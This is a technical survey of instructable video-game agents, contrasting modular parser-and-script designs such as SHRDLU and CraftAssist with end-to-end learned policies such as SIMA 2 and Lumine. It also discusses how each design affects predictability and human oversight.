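# Modular and end-to-end control of instructable game agents: predictability and human oversight

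## What are modular and end-to-end game agents?

An instructable game agent is a program that acts in a video game by following instructions a person gives in ordinary language. The instructions range from small tasks, such as fetching wood, to projects that take hours. The agent has to connect the words to things in the game world and then produce the movements that carry out the instruction. Designs range from modular to end-to-end. In a modular agent, separate parts for language, memory and action pass data to one another in defined formats, and hand-written scripts often carry out the actions. In an end-to-end agent, one trained network maps the instruction and the screen directly to key presses, and no hand-written code decides what the agent does.

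*CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes a modular agent that acts as an assistant in the building game Minecraft. In the paper's worked example, the agent is told "Go to the blue house". It first translates the sentence into a small record that lists the type of sentence as a command, the action as a move, and the destination as an object with the name "house" and the colour "blue". It then searches its memory for an object with those two tags, reads off the coordinates and starts a hand-written routine that walks there.

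An end-to-end agent has no variable that records the position of the house. Its network receives the instruction and the current picture, outputs an action such as "hold the forward key and turn slightly left", and then repeats the process with the next picture. Training has shaped the network's weights so that blue walls on the left make a left turn more likely.

### The two designs as functions

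A policy is a rule that gives the next action from what the agent observes and what it was told. An end-to-end agent consists of one learned policy,

π(a | o, l),

the probability of action a given observation o and instruction l. During the walk to the blue house l stays the same while o changes with every frame (in practice o usually includes some recent frames as well). The action is tiny, a key or a nudge of the mouse, and the agent either draws one at random from the distribution or takes the most probable one.

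SIMA 1, a Google DeepMind agent from 2024, is a very clear example of an end-to-end agent. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), it only mapped text instructions and current images to keyboard and mouse actions. Its successor, SIMA 2, has some hand-written code after the network. The model writes its actions as structured text, and a fixed parser converts the text into key presses. The control still counts as end-to-end because the parser does not determine where the agent goes.

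A modular agent is a composition of three functions. The parser P turns the instruction into a logical form, f = P(l), which is a structured and unambiguous statement of the request. The interpreter I combines the logical form with the memory m and returns a task, g = I(f, m), for instance "move to these coordinates". The executor E looks at the task and the current game state s and returns the next action. Put together:

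a = E(I(P(l), m), s)

In the assistant of Gray and colleagues, the parser takes only the text l as input, so it produces the same record whether or not a blue house exists. The interpreter has to check whether one does.

Like the end-to-end policy π, the modular composition takes in an instruction and some information about the world and returns an action, so one could write it as a π that puts all its probability on a single action. The designs differ internally. In the modular agent, somebody fixed the format of the outputs of f and g in advance, so a person can print them, compare them with the instruction, or replace one module and keep the others. A large end-to-end network also has many intermediate values, but nobody assigned them a meaning.

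### Another sense of "end-to-end"

Sometimes "end-to-end" means only "from the start of the game to its finish". In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft" by AI agents. Minecraft has no compulsory ending, but players treat killing a monster called the Ender Dragon as one, and *MineDojo* (2022), a collection of Minecraft tasks for testing agents, counts it as "beating the game". Four agents started from nothing in a random world and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

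They did so without looking at a screen or pressing a key. Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs, which a software library called Mineflayer ran in the game, and received text giving the player's position, health and inventory or an error message. The team ran 2,783 programs this way. These are program-writing agents, in which a language model writes new code for each goal. Their control is not end-to-end in the sense of π(a | o, l), the only sense of "end-to-end" that contrasts with "modular". *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction, noting that the result came through a semantic interface and not through native keyboard and mouse control. By contrast, SIMA 1's control ran from pixels to keys, but it could handle only short, direct orders.

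### From SHRDLU to the agents of 2026

The modular design is more than fifty years old. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes the MIT program that became known as SHRDLU. A person typed English sentences, and a simulated hand moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table on a display. It looked a little like a game, though it wasn't one. The program took between 5 and 20 seconds to process each sentence.

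The program translated "Pick up the red ball" into the expression (#PICKUP :B7), where :B7 was the ball's internal name, and then ran a fixed routine for picking things up. Such routines called one another. To grasp a block, the hand had to be empty and the top of the block clear, so the grasping routine called a clearing routine, which called a routine for putting objects elsewhere, which might in turn have to grasp something. The three elementary actions were moving the hand, grasping and letting go. The robot's "eye" was fictional, and the program began each session with complete data on the shape, size, colour and location of every object. Researchers now call this privileged state, meaning exact data about the world that a human player does not see on the screen.

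SHRDLU does not quite fit the formula above, because Winograd deliberately wove the parts together. The parser checked the meaning of each phrase against the scene while parsing. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two grammatical readings, and the program rejected the one that did not fit the current scene. When an order mentioned "a red ball" without meaning a particular one, the program passed the description to the action routine, which chose a ball that was easy to reach. So P also received the memory, and part of I sat inside E, which means SHRDLU had readable data but not a fully clean pipeline.

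Madge and Poesio (2024), in *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, trace research from Winograd to the Minecraft assistants of 2019. That work included a two-player building game in which an "architect" who knows the target structure instructs a "builder" who cannot see it. It also included an assistant from Gray and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, who considered "directly modelling the action distribution" from the chat text but chose a parser with scripted tasks. Their parser was a neural network, so a modular agent can still involve a good deal of learning, and the question is which of its parts are learned.

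Learned builders followed in 2020. Their networks took in the text and the state of the blocks and predicted a series of actions. By 2022 the IGLU contest drew entries of both kinds. Program-writing agents arrived in Minecraft with Voyager in 2023, and SIMA came out in 2024, followed by SIMA 2 in 2025. SIMA 2 has Google's Gemini model at its core and can write out its reasoning and reply to the user. The survey by Luo and colleagues shows a crowded field in 2026, with many mixed designs. One mixed design is PUBG Ally, a teammate already deployed in a commercial shooter. Its language model makes high-level choices while a faster control layer handles movement and combat. NitroGen, a learned agent that plays many games from the screen, is outside this group because it takes no language and so can't be instructed.

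### Three separate choices

"Modular" and "end-to-end" bundle together three choices that a designer can make independently.

One difference between game agents is how much a person can read of what lies between the order and the action. A logical form is fully readable to someone who knows the format. MineDreamer, one of the Minecraft agents in the survey by Luo and colleagues, generates a picture of the goal, which a person can at least look at. OmniJARVIS passes its controller "behaviour tokens", codes that a network learned from recorded play. These are technically an intermediate representation, but a person cannot read them without further tools.

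The second choice is whether the executor is fixed or learned. This is independent of whether the instructions it receives are readable, as the baseline agent from the organisers of the 2022 IGLU contest shows. Madge and Poesio describe a language module that turned the utterance into simplified structured instructions, and a second module, trained by reinforcement learning, that moved the agent and placed the blocks. A person could read exactly what the agent was supposed to build and still not know how it would move. Program-writing agents are harder to classify, because they write new code each time but the code calls fixed functions. MINDcraft, the agent that *MineCEraft* (2026) tests on construction tasks, uses a language model to write a plan and then code that draws on a predefined library of skills.

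Agents also differ in the information they receive. SIMA 2 gets video frames and no privileged state. The assistant of Gray and colleagues can look up the block type at any nearby position, including positions a human player could not see. The Gemini team of Faldor and colleagues went further and read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase.

| Family | Between order and action | Executor | Input |
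|---|---|---|---|
| Parser with scripted tasks (SHRDLU, CraftAssist) | Readable logical form | Fixed | Privileged state |
| Program-writing agent (the Gemini team, MINDcraft) | Readable code, new for each goal | New code on top of fixed functions | Mostly privileged state, as text |
| Planner and controller (PUBG Ally) | High-level choices or steps, often readable | Often learned | Pixels or game data |
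| Vision-language-action model with written reasoning (SIMA 2) | Readable text from the same network | Learned | Pixels |
| Plain end-to-end policy (SIMA 1) | Nothing readable | Learned | Pixels |

In a planner-and-controller agent, one model issues steps and a separate part carries them out. A vision-language-action model is a pretrained image-and-text model that developers have trained further to output actions. Given the order "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 identifies the red house down the street in a line of written reasoning, then heads there. Experiments are needed to determine whether such reasoning actually affects the key presses.

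The input column matters most for comparisons. Luo and colleagues point out that a ready-made interface to the game already contains knowledge of what one can do with objects, which an agent with only a keyboard and mouse has to learn. If a parser with scripts beats a network at finding the blue house, it may be only because the system with the parser had the coordinates.

### Predictability and the aims of an overseer

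An agent that contains no randomness can still be hard to predict. An agent is deterministic if the same observation and instruction always lead to the same action, which depends only on the agent. Predictability is how well a person can say beforehand what the agent will do with a given instruction in a given situation, so it also depends on what the person knows.

Any policy becomes deterministic if it always takes its most probable action, but its user may still be unable to predict what it will do. Game screens rarely repeat pixel for pixel, even a slightly different camera angle is a new input, and the user can only find out the response by running the network. By contrast, an agent with random jitter in its mouse movements may reach the blue house every time, and its user can confidently predict that it will.

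Fixed scripts can surprise people as well. When Winograd typed "pick up a big red block", SHRDLU first moved a green block on top of it, which the command hadn't mentioned. The Move task in CraftAssist finds a route by a search that destroys and replaces blocks if necessary, so an order to walk somewhere can send the agent through a wall. The advantage of a script is that someone can discover such behavior by reading it beforehand, and what they learn still applies in later runs.

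A person overseeing an agent wants to be able to predict what it will do with an order, diagnose the cause when it does something else, forbid certain actions outright, and stop a run that is under way. SHRDLU is an early illustration of what the first three require. It worked out its entire plan before moving the hand, so someone could in principle inspect the list of steps. When asked a series of "why did you do that?" questions, it printed the next goal up in its stored tree each time, ending with "because you asked me to", although it kept only the larger goals and no record of each hand movement. Some prohibitions were built into the action routines. For example, the routine for letting go failed unless something supported the object. As for stopping a run, Gray and colleagues define every task in their assistant as an interruptible process.

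Stopping a plain end-to-end policy is easy, at least crudely, because an overseer can cut off its key presses. The other three are harder. The policy has no plan to read beforehand and no goal tree to query afterwards. It also has no separate "break the wall" action that an overseer could forbid, because in Minecraft the same mouse button breaks walls and chops trees.

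## How does an instruction become a program run by fixed scripts?

CraftAssist, the Minecraft assistant from Facebook AI Research, is a good system for tracing an order from start to finish because its designers published the code, the training data and a description of every module. The bot joins a game server as an ordinary player, and people give it orders in the game's text chat. Gray and colleagues built it for creative mode, where players have unlimited blocks and can't be hurt, so it never has to gather materials or survive a fight.

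The program runs in a loop. On each pass, it handles any new chat message and any change to nearby blocks, then does a little more of its current task.

### From the chat message to the action dictionary

When a player types "go to the blue house", a module called the dialogue manager first checks the message for obscene or illegal words. It then passes the sentence to the semantic parser, a neural network that translates sentences into logical forms. The designers call the result an action dictionary:

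```
{
  "dialogue_type": "HUMAN_GIVE_COMMAND",
  "action": {
    "action_type": "MOVE",
    "location": {
      "location_type": "REFERENCE_OBJECT",
      "reference_object": {
        "has_colour": [0, [3, 3]],
        "has_name": [0, [4, 4]]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

(The 2019 paper prints it with some slips. MOVE has the key "location_type" instead of "action_type", the "location" level is missing, and the caption counts "house" as word 3. The grammar that Srinet, Jernite and colleagues (2020) set out in *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* has the nesting shown above.)

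MOVE and REFERENCE_OBJECT come from fixed lists that the designers wrote. The colour and the name are pointers to words in the sentence. In [0, [3, 3]], the 0 stands for the latest message and the pair gives the positions of the first and last words of the phrase. Numbering starts at zero, so "go" is word 0, "blue" is word 3 and "house" is word 4.

Because of the pointers, the parser does not need to have seen the word "blue" in training. It only has to recognise that word 3 is in the position of a colour, so it can produce a correct dictionary for an order about a mauve gazebo even if neither "mauve" nor "gazebo" appeared in training. But the pointers also let through words that mean nothing in the game. One crowd worker wrote "fill the entire tub with pepsi", and the reference dictionary gives "pepsi" as the block type. A later module has to detect that Minecraft has no such block.

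Jernite, Srinet and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *CraftAssist Instruction Parsing*, explain how the network fills in a dictionary. It turns each word into a vector, then works through the grammar's possible entries from the top down. For an entry n it computes a vector r_n from the sentence and from the entries it has already settled. The probability that the entry belongs in the dictionary is

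p(a_n = 1) = σ(r_n · p_n),

where p_n is another vector, which training has set for that entry, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the entry takes its value from a fixed list, the network also computes a probability for each value on the list. If the entry is a pointer, the network computes probabilities for its first and last word. When it leaves an entry out, it skips everything nested inside. This network chooses only among entries in the grammar, so it can misread an order but it can't come up with a new kind of action.

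The probability of a whole dictionary is the product of these smaller probabilities, so a parser is more likely to make a mistake on a long order. A network that made each of seven choices correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get the whole dictionary right about 70% of the time. The best parser that Srinet and colleagues tested got 61% of dictionaries entirely right.

Some messages are not orders. A question such as "what is that?" gets the type GET_MEMORY, and a statement such as "that brown thing is a shed" gets PUT_MEMORY, which adds a fact to the bot's memory. The rest get NOOP, for "no operation". Jernite and colleagues used lines of film dialogue to teach the parser what to ignore.

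### From the dictionary to coordinates

The dialogue manager now picks a "dialogue object", a script that handles one type of message. The script for commands, called the Interpreter, searches the bot's memory for the blue house.

The memory is a small SQLite database, a standard kind of database made of tables. It contains the positions of objects and animals, all past chat, the current and past tasks, and facts in the form of triples, such as (object 17, has_colour, blue). Whether the search finds the blue house depends on how these facts got there:

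- An object is a connected group of blocks that do not occur naturally, or that a player or bot put there. The bot periodically scans its surroundings for such groups. A house that touches its garden wall is therefore one object together with the wall.
- The colour comes from a fixed rule based on the object's most common types of block. A white house with a blue roof would probably go down as white.
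- The name usually comes from a player, who at some point typed something like "that object is a house". Neural networks for perception may add tags as well.

A blue house that nobody has named may therefore have no "house" tag, so the search can find nothing even when the bot is standing in front of it. In unclear cases, the Interpreter can ask the player a clarifying question. If the search succeeds, the Interpreter creates a Move task with the house's coordinates as its target.

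### From coordinates to single steps

The Move task compares the bot's position with the target and finds a route with A*, a standard search algorithm from the 1960s. A* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always picks the one with the smallest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to position n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the target. Suppose the bot stands at (0, 64, 0), the house is at (30, 64, 12), and each step moves the bot one block along one axis. A simple estimate adds up the differences, so h is 42 at the start. On flat, open ground the search runs almost straight to the target and returns a route of 42 steps. If there is a lake in between, positions near the water turn out to lead nowhere cheaply, their f rises, and the search spreads sideways until it gets around. As long as h never overestimates the remaining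 cost, the route that A* returns is the cheapest one.

The task then sends the steps to the game one at a time. This stage uses no neural network. Given the same start, target and map, and a fixed rule for breaking ties, the search always returns the same route, although that route can lead through a wall.

### Tasks that call other tasks

Besides Move, the bot has scripts to build, destroy, dig, fill holes, create animals and dance. It keeps its tasks on a stack, a list from which the program always takes the item it added last. On each pass of the main loop, the bot advances only the task on top. A task can put another task on top of itself, much as one function calls another. Every task must still work after long pauses between its steps.

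The order "build a house to the left of the dark grey church", shortened from an example in the parser papers, shows why. In its dictionary, the action type is BUILD, the object to build is named "house", and the location has the direction LEFT and a reference object described as "dark grey" and a "church". The Interpreter finds the church in memory and shifts its coordinates to the left from the speaker's point of view, so the same order from a player behind the church would put the house in a different place.

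A house is stored in memory as a schematic S, which assigns a block type to each relative position r. To build the house at location L, the Build task goes through the schematic and places a block of type S(r) at each position L + r. The bot can place a block only from close by. The table shows the stack throughout the job, which is interrupted halfway.

| Event | Stack, top first | What the bot does |
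|---|---|---|
| The Interpreter creates the task | Build | Is too far from the site, so Build adds a Move |
| The next passes of the loop | Move, Build | Walks to the site |
| The bot arrives and Move ends | Build | Places blocks |
| The player types "go to the blue house" | Move, Build | Walks off, leaving the new house half built |
| The bot reaches the blue house | Build | Is too far away again, so Build adds another Move |
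| The next passes of the loop | Move, Build | Walks back |
| The bot arrives and Move ends | Build | Places the remaining blocks |

The stack lets the agent visit the blue house partway through building another house by combining two scripts, neither of which depends on the details of the other, so nobody had to write a script for that combination. The stack also makes a new order interrupt an old one. A player who wants two buildings in a particular order can write "build a house and then a tower". The 2020 grammar represents this as a sequence, and the program then has to keep the tower's task below the house's on the stack.

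Two tasks, Undo and Loop, take other tasks as input. Undo reverses the effects of an earlier task, by default the latest. Loop repeats a task until some condition holds, as in "dig until you hit bedrock". The 2020 grammar has two named conditions for moving and digging, which are reaching a certain type of block and "never". "Follow me" can be a Move that repeats with the condition "never" until a player stops it.

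### What the fixed format leaves out

An action dictionary is unambiguous, but it may still be a poor record of what the person wanted. For "move north for 5 minutes", one of the commands annotated by Srinet and colleagues, the reference dictionary gives the direction as FRONT, because the grammar's list of directions has left, right, front and back but no points of the compass. Where the bot goes then depends on which way someone is facing. For another command, "destroy the hut near the big tree", the dictionary gives the target as an object called "hut" and leaves out the tree, although the grammar has a place for it. In a village with several huts, the bot could destroy the wrong one.

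The parser is trained to reproduce these answers, so a parser that did so perfectly would repeat their mistakes. The answers come from crowd workers, who answered multiple-choice questions about each sentence without having to learn the grammar. Three workers labelled each of 6,775 commands. At least two agreed on the exact dictionary for 6,693 commands, but all three agreed for only 2,872. Some of that disagreement must be carelessness, but people who understand a sentence can also differ on how to represent it as a dictionary.

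Other commands have no form. "Move the rabbit into the box" and "please change the barn to a shop" both got the label OTHERACTION, which means the bot has no action of that kind.

### The designers' case for and against

Gray and colleagues give several reasons for parsing instructions into a program instead of learning a direct mapping from language and game state to actions.

Once the request is clear, carrying it out in Minecraft is usually simple. A walk to a distant object may take hundreds of steps, and a learned policy has to choose each one, while a path search needs only two positions and a map. This advantage depends heavily on access to the game's internal state. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019), who explain the wider research programme in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, point out that their scripts read this state directly and that the same basic actions would be hard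 to script in the real world or in some other games.

Training data for a parser is also cheaper, because people only have to write and label sentences, whereas a direct mapping needs recordings of people carrying out orders. Jernite and colleagues wrote 3,900 templates that produce sentences together with their dictionaries, and used them to generate 800,000 training examples. One template combines a word for moving, a phrase like "a little" and a direction to produce "go a little to the left" and the correct dictionary. They still had to pay crowd workers for about 32,000 rewordings, because a parser trained only on templates coped badly with the way people phrase things. Szlam and colleagues saw no good source of data for end-to-end training, because recordings of normal play don't show an assistant taking orders, and hiring people to play the assistant does not scale.

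The designers hoped that the language part would transfer, too. For another game with similar actions, a developer could rewrite the Interpreter and the scripts and keep the parser. They also expected the database to make the bot easier to debug, since a developer can look up what the bot has stored about the world, and easier to extend, since new blueprints are new rows in a table.

Their case against the design is about as strong as their case for it. The bot can only pursue objectives that the action dictionary can express. A new ability usually requires a new structure in the grammar, new code in the dialogue object that handles it, and new training examples for the parser. For the rabbit and the box, a developer would also need a script for carrying animals. An end-to-end model with a simpler set of actions might only need more data, and might generalise better.

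Errors also compound along the pipeline. If the parser marks "blue" as the name of the house, the Interpreter searches for an object called "blue", and no later stage checks this against the sentence. The parser also can't use the scene to choose between two readings, although SHRDLU could do this in 1971. Gray and colleagues planned to remove this strict separation between the parser and the state of the world. They concede that a database of this kind "can be brittle and limited".

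How much the fixed range of objectives matters depends on what people ask for. Szlam and colleagues expected most requests to cover a tiny fraction of what is possible in the game. If so, an assistant that handles the common requests is already useful, even if it fails at the rare ones, and its makers can improve it while people use it. They compare it to commercial voice assistants, which companies build from modules because they have to do many simple tasks reliably and predictably.

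In 2019 this was a forecast, but later data gives it some support. About 14% of the distinct commands that Srinet and colleagues collected fell outside the grammar. The share was about the same among people who had read a description of the bot's abilities and among players who had not. Counting repeats, the share would be lower if players mostly repeat ordinary commands like "come here".

The other 86% would not necessarily work. "Please build a garden" has a valid dictionary, but the bot still needs a blueprint for a garden. Szlam and colleagues wrote that scripts and hard-coded perception would "not be sufficient for real progress". They saw both as a way to start working on language and learning from players without first solving movement and vision.

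### From droidlet to the modular agents of 2026

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists CraftAssist's code as archived, with the last change in November 2020. Its successor was droidlet, a platform for building robots and game bots from interchangeable modules, described in *droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021). Facebook announced the platform on 30 July 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's modular 'droidlet' platform is a one-stop shop for building smarter robots* (2021).

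Droidlet tested the hope of transfer by running the same basic agent in Minecraft, in a simulator of indoor spaces, and on a Locobot, a small wheeled robot with an arm. The order "go to the chair" passes through much the same stages on the robot as the order about the blue house. If there are several chairs in memory, the robot goes to the one nearest to where the person is pointing or looking, or to the one nearest to itself if it has no record of that. If there are none, it asks. Droidlet replaces the stack with a priority queue, so the agent runs the most urgent task first rather than the latest.

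The robot has no privileged access to the state of its world, so the facts in its memory have to come from a camera. A neural network detects objects of 38 classes and labels them with up to 298 properties. The interpreter reads from the same kind of memory whether a game or a camera has filled it. Most of the tasks were still hand-written scripts. The exception was grasping, for which the team used a learned model. This fits the earlier warning that actions are hard to script outside Minecraft. The parser kept its architecture, but Pratik and colleagues extended its grammar and training data to cover grasping and more complex searches and conditions. The modular architecture therefore transferred to the robot, but each new ability still required changes to several modules.

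Droidlet also came with a dashboard that shows a map of the objects in memory, the queues of tasks and dialogue, and the latest logical forms. A user can correct labels there while the robot is running, and the corrections can become training data.

By 2026 language models had taken over some of the work in modular game agents. *AutoRPG* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests mobile role-playing games by fighting monsters in them. Before a fight, a language model chooses a team of characters and an order of attacks. During the fight, five modules track the monster, attack, move, dodge, and free the character when it is frozen, climbing or swimming. Most use fixed rules and small neural networks, and a small vision-language-action model handles only the complicated dodges. AutoRPG takes no orders from a player, so it isn't an instructable agent, but it is evidence about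 modular control in a modern game without access to the game's internal data.

In ten trials of each of ten fights in *Genshin Impact*, AutoRPG won every trial of the eight easy to hard fights and none of the two very hard ones. BetterGI, an older program that relies on scripts, removed all of the monster's health in six fights. NitroGen, the learned agent that plays many games from the screen, removed 62% of the monster's health on average in one easy fight and 7% or less in all the others. However, AutoRPG's tracker had trained on 1,000 to 2,750 labelled pictures of each monster. The comparison is therefore partly between a specialist and a generalist, so it would not show which kind of control is better even if NitroGen took instructions.

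Varkos, a dog companion for the role-playing game *Skyrim*, is closer to CraftAssist because it takes orders. *I Built an AI Companion That Actually Plays With You*, by its developer Kalogiros (2026), describes how the program turns the player's spoken requests into multi-step plans that refer to actual objects and events in the game. In one demonstration, the player tells the dog to wait until an arrow goes into the sky and then bring over a potion. The program stores the arrow as a future trigger, waits until the game reports the impact, and continues with the plan. CraftAssist's two named stop conditions could not have expressed that trigger. Kalogiros stresses that "nothing is pre-scripted", but he seems to mean the plans, since the dog still acts through the game's own data and body controls.

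The only evidence for Varkos is the developer's own videos, with no success rates. In one of them, the dog fetches the wrong sword and the player has to correct it. The design also lacks some of the fixedness that made CraftAssist's scripts easy to study. A stored emotional state can affect whether and how the dog fights, and a large language model gradually rewrites the dog's personality during the game. The system can also overwrite parts of its own code, although it keeps old versions and can restore them. A player who has learned how the dog carries out an order can't assume it will do the same a few weeks later.

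## How does a learned policy turn an instruction into key presses?

CraftAssist can walk to the blue house because a programmer wrote a walking routine and the game supplied a map. A learned policy whose only view of the game is the screen has neither. Its developers record people playing and train a network to press the same keys, which is called imitation learning.

### Learning from recordings of play

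At each moment t, a recording contains the frames up to that point, o_≤t, and the person's action a_t, meaning the keys held down and the movement of the mouse. If the recording also comes with an instruction l, training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l)

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's action. Suppose the instruction is "go to the blue house", the house is on the left, and the person holds the forward key while turning left. If the network gave this action a probability of 0.01, the term is about 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11.

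The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people take each action. If a lake blocks the way and 70% of players go around it to the left, a perfectly trained network gives "left" a probability of 70% at the shore. Unlike CraftAssist's path search, an agent that samples its actions from these probabilities will go left in some runs and right in others. The loss measures only how closely the network copies each action, not whether the agent reaches the house, so the network learns the players' detours and mistakes along with their skills.

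Another weakness is that recordings only cover situations that people get into. An agent that drifts slightly off course can end up stuck behind a fence where no recorded player ever stood, and its training gives it little guidance on how to get out. *Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes an agent for the role-playing game *Genshin Impact* whose designers addressed this by keeping stretches in which players wandered aimlessly or made confusing moves, which they found to contain "valuable corner cases". They removed 95% of the idle moments, though, presumably so that the agent would not learn to stand still.

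Recordings that include the key presses are much scarcer than ordinary gameplay videos. *NitroGen* (2026) therefore uses online videos in which players display their button presses on the screen. A separate model extracts the presses from the video, which gave the team 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games. But the display doesn't show what the player was trying to do.

### Writing key presses as text

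A commercial game does not pause while the network computes. Lumine looks at a new frame every 200 milliseconds, or five times a second, which is roughly human reaction time. Players press and release keys faster than that, so at each step Lumine predicts six action chunks of 33 milliseconds each, or 30 a second. The paper gives this example of a single step, in which the character runs to a treasure chest and opens it:

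```
92 0 0; Shift W; Shift W; Shift W; F W; F W; F
```

The first three numbers turn the view 92 units to the right, with no vertical movement or scrolling. The other six entries list the keys that are down in each chunk. For the first 100 milliseconds the character dashes forward (Shift and W). It then keeps moving while the policy presses F to try to open the chest, and in the last chunk only F is down. A key stays down across consecutive chunks that list it and is released when the next chunk omits it.

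To the model, this line is ordinary text. The model writes it one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or a number. The probability of the whole action is the product

π(a_t | o_≤t, l) = Π_k p(y_k | y_<k, o_≤t, l),

where y_k is the k-th token and y_<k are the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the imitation loss becomes the standard loss for training a language model. Developers can therefore take an existing image-and-text model and simply continue its training on gameplay. Lumine's designers mixed in about 20% ordinary web data so that the model would not lose its general knowledge.

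The model also has to finish writing an action before the next frame is due. In a blog post about the paper, Hussey reports that a typical action of 20 tokens took 3,655 milliseconds at first, and that optimisations reduced this to about 130 milliseconds at best.

A one-minute walk to the blue house takes Lumine 300 steps and 1,800 action chunks. A person reading the list of actions sees only key presses and releases.

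### Attaching words to play

A network trained only on play does what players tend to do. To make it follow instructions, developers need recordings that pair each stretch of play with an instruction. *SIMA 2* describes two ways of collecting them.

In the first, one person plays freely and later writes descriptions of what they were doing, each matched to particular frames. In the second, which the team calls Setter-Solver, one person (the Setter) watches the game and gives live instructions to another (the Solver), who controls the character. The Setter can affect the game only through these instructions.

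Both methods can pair the words "go to the blue house" with ten seconds of walking, but the words cause the walk only in the second method, where the Setter instructs the Solver. If the Setter had said "red house", the Solver would have gone somewhere else. In the first method, the lone player writes the description after playing. The player may have been heading to a forge behind the house and mentioned the house because the recording shows it. A network trained on many such examples can learn to respond to "go to the blue house" by running past the house.

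Live instructions probably also help teach the network to use the words. A person playing freely usually does what the situation suggests, such as chopping the tree in front of them when they have an axe. The network can then predict the action from the picture alone, and using the words barely lowers the loss. If a Setter tells the Solver to leave the tree and climb the hill, the network needs the words to predict what the Solver will do.

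Hindsight labels take less human work, though, because they need one person instead of two and a computer can do much of the labelling. For Lumine, people labelled 165 hours of play. A classifier trained on those labels then labelled all the recordings, and a language model, GPT-4.1, wrote captions. After filtering, 200 hours remained. Most of Lumine's instructions are therefore machine-written descriptions of what a player seemed to be doing.

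### SIMA 1 and SIMA 2

SIMA 1 learned more than 600 skills, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map", according to Google DeepMind (2025). Its vision components were pretrained, but it learned language from scratch, so it knew only the words in its labelled recordings. Unlike CraftAssist's parser, it could not pass an unfamiliar word on to a later module. According to *Lumine*, SIMA 1 could do tasks lasting about ten seconds.

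SIMA 2 is built around Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. In one of the examples in *SIMA 2*, a user playing the space game *No Man's Sky* asks the agent to check out some egg-shaped objects and report what they are made of. The agent handles this in a loop:

1. The game sends the current frame at a resolution of 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels).
2. The frame joins a history that also contains the user's messages and the model's own earlier reasoning and replies.
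3. The model continues this history with text, which can be reasoning, a reply to the user, a chunk of actions, or several of these. The model determines which at each step.
4. Fixed code converts the action text into presses of 96 possible keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements.
5. The game moves on and sends another frame.

SIMA 2 confirmed the request, went to one of the objects, used the text that appeared on the screen there, and answered that the objects seemed to be plants containing carbon. CraftAssist would look up the answer to such a question in its database, but SIMA 2 has no database, so it has to go to the objects to find out.

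SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. This ability must have come from Gemini's earlier training on text.

#### Supervised training

The team started with a finished Gemini Flash-Lite model and trained it to produce the recorded actions from the frames and an instruction. The recordings came from three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. Most were free play or Setter-Solver sessions, which the team cut into spans with one instruction each. Others were set tasks, such as "Craft a stone axe", that started from a saved game and ended when the player considered the task done or time ran out. As with Lumine, the team mixed in non-gameplay data, which it found crucial for preserving the model's dialogue and reasoning.

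People don't write down their thoughts while they play, so the recordings contain no reasoning and little dialogue for the model to imitate. The team selected a relatively small number of good examples and had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and replies to match what was happening on the screen, and called the result bridge data. The reasoning is another kind of hindsight label because it was written after the play was recorded.

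The bridge data also include stretches in which the agent does nothing after completing a task. An assistant that has fetched the wood should wait for its next order, but people playing freely rarely stop when a task is done, so an agent that only imitated free play might move on to something else.

#### Reinforcement learning

After imitation, the agent practised. The team prepared tasks that each consisted of a saved game state, an instruction, and a function that checks whether the agent has succeeded. Training then increases the expected reward

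J(θ) = E[R(τ, l)],

where τ is a complete run of the agent under its current weights and R is the reward for that run given instruction l. In simple terms, actions from successful runs become more likely. The keys that a person would have pressed no longer matter, so the agent can find faster methods than its teachers used, or odd ones that nobody thought of.

The team got most of the tasks by putting people into random game states and asking them to suggest things one could do from there. It made more by running the checking functions over all its recordings. Wherever a function detected that a player had completed something, the team paired that moment with a nearby game state to make a new task. It discarded any task that a person could not finish within the time limit. Some tasks rewarded correct answers to questions about the scene, and some gave extra rewards meant to make the agent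 better at following instructions and easier to control.

An end-to-end agent can therefore still depend on hand-written code. SIMA 2's designers wrote code that recognises when a task is complete and left the network to learn the rest, whereas CraftAssist's designers wrote code that carries out the task itself. SIMA 2's approach only works for orders whose outcome code can check. It is easy to write a checking function for "gather wood", but it would be hard to write one for "build something that looks nice next to the church".

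#### Results in the trained games

SIMA 2's average success rate in the games and environments it trained on is about double SIMA 1's and close to that of human players. The team tested both agents on new saved states within those games and measured success in three ways. In the research environments, the exact game state shows whether the agent has completed a task, such as lifting a cube. In commercial games, a program mostly looks for text on the screen, such as a message that appears when the player picks something up. For tasks without a usable signal, five people watched each video and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

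A program that looks for on-screen text can wrongly record a success when an agent triggers the text by accident and carries on. Some tests therefore require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some allow only a few more actions after the task is complete. SIMA 1 scores lower on these stricter tests than on the ones in its 2024 paper, so the success rates reported there are not a fair baseline for SIMA 2.

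Time limits also make the near-parity between SIMA 2 and people harder to interpret. The human players knew the games but had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, because of delays in the system, or because they couldn't work the controls as smoothly as the agent. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was almost level with them at interacting with things and managing objects, but further behind at gathering resources and fighting.

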